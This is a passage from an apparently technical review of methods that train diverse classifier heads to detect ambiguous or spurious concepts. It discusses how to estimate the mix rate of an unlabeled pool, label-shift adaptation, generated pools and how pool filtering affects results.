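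Turning the signal into a single number is harder. Daniels and colleagues keep the highest bound within the 20th percentile of the smoothed loss, but elsewhere describe the threshold as 20% of the loss's range. These rules can give different answers because, if the true mix rate is high, most bounds have a low loss, and a percentile rule would reject many of them over small random differences. Daniels and colleagues also chose the threshold using the true mix rates and test accuracy, and call it ad hoc. The experiments therefore show that the loss contains information about the mix rate, but not that a user could recover the rate on a new dataset.

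The search also requires a lot of computation. A user needs 65 training runs to try total bounds from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, with bounds for the rarer kind from zero to half the total in steps of 0.05. Even a finer grid could not distinguish very low rates with batches of 64, because ACE selects the same number of examples for bounds of 0.001 and 0.01.

There is also a question of what the method measures. It finds how much of the pool the heads can disagree on cheaply, which may differ from the share on which the intended and unintended concepts conflict. The pools from earlier sections give three different results:

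- If every pool photograph has a border that source photographs lack, flexible heads can disagree on any share of the pool, so even a bound near 1 might look acceptable.
- In the pool with a camera concept, the loss would stay low up to a bound of about 0.45. At that bound, ACE favors heads that use the camera over the pair that learns animal and background.
- In the pool with 30% trucks and 10% conflicting photographs, the method would suggest a bound of about 0.4. This is a poor estimate of the mix rate but a good setting for ACE, because the heads can reach 0.4 only by disagreeing on the conflicting photographs as well as the trucks.

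Validation loss is more dependable for choosing among ACE models once the user has settled on a bound. Daniels and colleagues found that it correlated almost perfectly with test accuracy. For DivDis and D-BAT, the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate, so validation loss is least useful for tuning these methods when the pool's mix rate doesn't suit them.

### Raising the bound gradually

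With a final bound b and a schedule of T epochs, ACE's gradually rising bound after t epochs is

b · min(t / T, 1).

If the final bound is 0.5 and the schedule lasts five epochs, the bound rises by 0.1 after each epoch. Daniels and colleagues adapted this schedule from pseudo-labeling methods, which also phase in a model's own predictions as training targets.

The schedule helps most when the bound is too high, as their runs without it showed. This is probably because the heads first learn to disagree on real conflicts, while the quota is still small, and the pressure from a larger quota then has to overcome what they have learned.

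This delays the harm from a bad bound but does not correct the bound. If the true mix rate is 0.1, the schedule above passes it after one epoch, and all later training pushes the heads toward artificial disagreement. Early stopping may not help, because Daniels and colleagues compute the validation loss with the final bound throughout. The schedule would probably protect less in longer training runs, where the heads spend more time at the full bound.

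A user could also watch for when the loss starts to climb during a single run. This would take much less compute than a grid of runs, but the loss also changes as the heads learn, so the two effects would be hard to separate.

### Estimating changed correlations from unlabeled data

Methods from domain adaptation can estimate how a correlation differs between the source data and new unlabeled data. *Beyond Invariance* (Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2022) describes one such method, test-time label-shift adaptation. In the cow and camel task, it would estimate the share of each combination of animal and background in the pool. The mix rate would then be the share of cows on sand plus the share of camels on grass.

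Let y be the animal, z the background and x the photograph. The method trains a classifier to predict both y and z from x, then counts how often each combination occurs in the source data. It assumes that photographs of any given combination look the same in both settings, so that only the frequencies change. Under that assumption,

p_pool(y, z | x) ∝ [ p_source(y, z | x) / p_source(y, z) ] · p_pool(y, z).

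The last term is unknown, so the method estimates it by expectation-maximization (EM), starting from the source frequencies. Each round uses the current estimate of the frequencies to calculate how likely each pool photograph is to show each combination, then averages those probabilities over the pool to get the next estimate.

This cannot work if the source data has no conflicting examples. The source frequency of cows on sand is then zero, and a classifier that has learned the source data well also gives the combination a probability of zero, so the fraction in the formula becomes zero divided by zero. EM's starting estimate for cows on sand is also zero, and EM can't raise it because it only multiplies it. Replacing the zeros with small numbers would let the calculation run, but the result would depend on which numbers were chosen.

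Adding background labels would not solve this. Under a complete spurious correlation, "grass" and "cow" label exactly the same source photographs, so the background labels give the classifier no new information.

The experiments that support the method used source data with some exceptions to the correlation. Sun and colleagues trained on colored digits and chest X-rays in which about 5% of examples went against the correlation, then tested on 21 mixes ranging from complete correlation to complete reversal. On the digits, the method with 512 unlabeled examples did nearly as well as a version given the true frequencies. The ordinary version of Waterbirds also contains exceptions, and there the method raised average accuracy from 93.2% with ERM to 95.2%. Adaptation does not always help. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the method scored 85.0%, against 88.0% for ERM.

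Generalized Prevalence Adjustment, from Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration*, estimates a slightly different quantity. In the animal task, this would be the share of photographs on sand that show cows. One network learns

p(y | x, z) / p(y | z),

which should be the same everywhere, and a second learns p(y | z) separately for each place. At a new site, EM updates only the second network. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays from sites where the share of patients with pneumonia ranged from 5% to 64%, and it had higher F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) than the baselines at both test sites.

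The method has the same problem with a complete spurious correlation. If no source photograph on sand shows a cow, both parts of the ratio are zero for cows on sand. The method can make predictions at a new site without background labels there, but it then estimates only the overall share of cows, which does not determine the mix rate. It also requires the user to know and record every relevant confounding feature during training. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how much unlabeled data a new site needs.

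A related limit probably applies to the 2026 method from Kim and colleagues, which allows for scarce unlabeled data. It assumes that the correct labeling rule in the new setting is a mixture of rules learned from different parts of the source data. If every part has the same complete correlation and ERM learns to classify by background from each, a mixture of those rules still classifies by background.

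All these EM estimates also depend on calibration: predictions made with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) recommends correcting the classifier's confidence on held-out data before running EM. This correction seems worthwhile but not always essential. In a simulation, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) found that estimated class frequencies became less accurate as calibration worsened, especially when predictions were underconfident, but stayed far closer to the truth than uncorrected frequencies. But calibration on source data can't supply the missing information about cows on sand.

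These methods are therefore most useful for a user who already knows about the background and has some labeled exceptions, because that user could estimate the pool's mix rate and set ACE's bound accordingly. Someone still trying to find out whether the labels are ambiguous does not have that knowledge or those labeled exceptions.

### Estimating the rate from a few labels

Labeling a random sample of the pool is a simpler approach. If ERM has learned the background, it misclassifies exactly the conflicting photographs, so its error rate on the sample estimates the mix rate. The user doesn't have to know that the background is the problem. Counting the errors on cows and camels separately also gives the rate for each direction, and ACE requires both rates.

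With 100 labels and a mix rate of 0.1, the estimate would usually fall between 0.04 and 0.16, and a user could choose a bound near the lower end of that range. At a mix rate of 0.01, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no conflicting photographs. Ordinary mistakes by the classifier would make the estimate too high, and a classifier that used a blend of animal and background could make it too low.

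This requires more labels than the 16 that DivDis normally uses to choose a head. However, the user could also use the same labels to choose between the heads after training.

### Mixing the losses

Benoit and colleagues suggest combining disagreement losses in proportions that depend on an estimate of the spurious ratio. They did not test this, but a short calculation shows which pools it could help with.

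Take two confident heads that each split the pool evenly and disagree on a share d of it. Give the DivDis loss, in bits, a weight of w and the D-BAT loss a weight of 1 − w. Apart from a constant, the combined loss is

w · (1 − H(d)) − (1 − w) · c · d,

where H is the binary entropy and c is how much lower the D-BAT loss is on an example where the heads disagree. At 99% confidence, c is about 3.9 nats. The combined loss is lowest when

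d / (1 − d) = 2^(c · (1 − w) / w).

The right-hand side is never below 1, so d is never below 0.5. Mixing the two losses can suit any mix rate from 0.5 to 1, but none below 0.5. Pools from ordinary use are more likely to have rates below 0.5, and for those the user would need a different kind of loss, such as ACE with a low bound.

Even above 0.5, the proportions would be hard to set. A weight of 0.71 on DivDis matches a mix rate of 0.75 when the heads are 99% confident. If they become 99.9% confident, c rises to 6.2 and the same weights favor disagreement on 85% of the pool. The user might have to adjust the weights during training or limit the heads' confidence.

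### Collecting a pool with a chosen mix

Benoit and colleagues also suggest collecting unlabeled data with a particular spurious ratio. This could help more than changing the loss, because it can supply conflicting examples that an ordinary pool lacks. For example, someone who suspects that the background is the spurious feature could look for photographs from dry regions where people keep cattle, without labeling any of them.

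The mix rate depends on how often each animal appears on each background, so balancing the backgrounds alone is not enough to correct it. The invented pool of 1,000 photographs has 510 on grass and 490 on sand, yet its mix rate is only 0.1, because most animals on grass are cows and most on sand are camels. Raising the rate to 0.5 by removing agreeing photographs would leave only 200, and the user would have to know both labels to decide which ones to remove.

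A specially collected pool may also differ in other ways, such as having new cameras or lighting, and the heads could learn to disagree about those differences instead. Because the user chose the mix, the rate of disagreement on this pool no longer indicates how often the ambiguity would matter in deployment.

### Making a pool from the source data

Instead of collecting a pool, a user could alter source examples until the heads disagree on them. Pagliardini and colleagues did this for a two-dimensional toy problem. Starting from a point x, they searched for a small change δ that minimizes the D-BAT loss:

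δ* = argmin A(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε limits the size of the change. The second head then trained to disagree on the altered points and learned a different boundary from the first.

Pagliardini and colleagues say this does not work for deep networks with complex inputs such as images. Tiny changes to an image can easily alter a network's prediction, so the search finds disagreement without producing a new combination of features. A picture of a cow on grass is still an agreeing example after its pixels are slightly altered.

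Generative models can make larger changes. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on source data with a complete spurious correlation. These models create images by gradually removing noise, and some of the images they generated showed combinations absent from the source data, such as a shape in a color it never had there. The researchers' method, DiffDiv, uses 3,000 generated images as the pool.

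The diffusion model's images were useful only when training stopped partway through. Earlier in training, the model produced many new combinations but poor images. Later, it reproduced the source data accurately, including the correlation. To measure the share of new combinations on a dataset of simple colored shapes, Scimeca and colleagues used a classifier trained on every combination. A user whose data contains a complete spurious correlation would not have the examples needed to train one.

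The experiment used ensembles of 100 networks trained with five disagreement losses, including one adapted from DivDis, and compared generated pools with real images in which the features were uncorrelated. The table shows the share of networks that relied mainly on something other than the shortcut. Without a disagreement loss, this share was zero on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Best loss, real pool | Best loss, generated pool | DivDis loss, real pool | DivDis loss, generated pool |
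|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites (shapes) | color | 16% | 11% | 14% | 6% |
| UTKFace (faces) | ethnicity | 38% | 23% | 6% | 2% |
| CelebA (faces) | pale skin | 14% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

Generated pools achieved some of the effect of real ones without extra data collection. Fewer networks stopped relying on the shortcut than with real pools, but a small share may be enough to detect an ambiguity, since only one network needs to have learned another concept. The overall diversity scores overstate the success of generated pools, because those scores were almost always within 5% of the scores for real pools.

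Accuracy on held-out images from the original data also fell. On UTKFace, it fell from 92.0% without a disagreement loss to 81.6% with the loss that worked best on generated images. On CelebA, it fell from 85.7% to 65.0%. Accuracy fell with real pools too, though by less for the best losses on these two datasets. Heads that have learned a second valid concept should still fit the original data, so at least some of the disagreement was probably artificial. Visible flaws in the generated images could also make artificial disagreement easier by helping a network tell those images from source images.

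### Methods that need no pool

Some methods use only the labeled source data, so they don't depend on the mix of the unlabeled data. Benoit and colleagues describe one group of these methods, developed by Teney and colleagues, that trains several models whose predictions depend on different parts of the input. These methods compare the models' input gradients, which measure how much a small change to each part of an input would affect the prediction.

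Two heads could satisfy this requirement on the digit-and-photograph images by looking at different halves of each image. Color and shape are harder to separate because they occupy the same pixels. The heads could also use different patches of grass, which would give them different gradients but the same concept. Pagliardini and colleagues also note that when a version uses a fixed, pretrained network to extract features, no head can recover a feature that the network has discarded.

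Benoit and colleagues report that DivDis and D-BAT outperform the gradient methods by a large margin when the spurious correlation is complete or nearly complete. This suggests that an unlabeled pool is worth using despite its problems. Methods that don't use a pool may still be useful when no suitable one exists, and a user could test the resulting heads on any conflicting examples found later.

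### Filtering the pool

Many filters that could remove trucks, corrupted files and poisoned examples work by finding inputs that look unlike the source data. They may also remove images worth keeping, such as a cow on sand, which also looks different.

The earlier pool with 300 trucks shows how much this could matter. Suppose a filter removes 95% of the trucks and 5% of the agreeing photographs. The result depends on what it does with the conflicting ones:

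| | Agreeing | Conflicting | Trucks | Mix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 600 | 100 | 300 | 10% |
| Filter removes 5% of conflicting photographs | 570 | 95 | 15 | 14% |
| Filter removes 80% of conflicting photographs | 570 | 20 | 15 | 3% |

Both filters remove nearly all the trucks, but one makes the ambiguity easier to find and the other makes it much harder. A user who checked only how many trucks were left would not notice the difference.

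Filters that depend on disagreement between classifiers are especially risky. The ensembles that Țifrea and colleagues trained to recognize unfamiliar classes might also disagree on photographs of cows in the desert, and a filter that removed those photographs would remove the evidence the user needs. A filter based on the features of an ordinary classifier could instead remove too little. If those features describe only the background, the filter would keep photographs of trucks on sand along with those of cows on sand.

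Daniels and colleagues suggest that methods for detecting unusual inputs, or measures of model uncertainty, might help estimate the mix rate during training. They warn that these methods would have to avoid flagging examples from a different setting on which the concepts still agree, such as a cow on grass photographed with a new camera. Counting such examples as conflicting would make the estimated mix rate too high.

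It is safer to filter examples by what makes them foreign than by whether they are unusual. For example, a separate animal detector could keep any photograph that contains a cow or a camel, whatever the background, if the detector works on unusual backgrounds. The user needs to know what belongs in the pool, but doesn't need to know which concepts might conflict.

The user can also look at what the filter removed. In the worse case above, it removed 395 photographs, of which 80 were conflicting. A random sample of 20 would have about a 99% chance of including at least one cow on sand or camel on grass. This check is easy for photographs, but for tissue images or computer programs it requires someone who can recognize a conflicting example.
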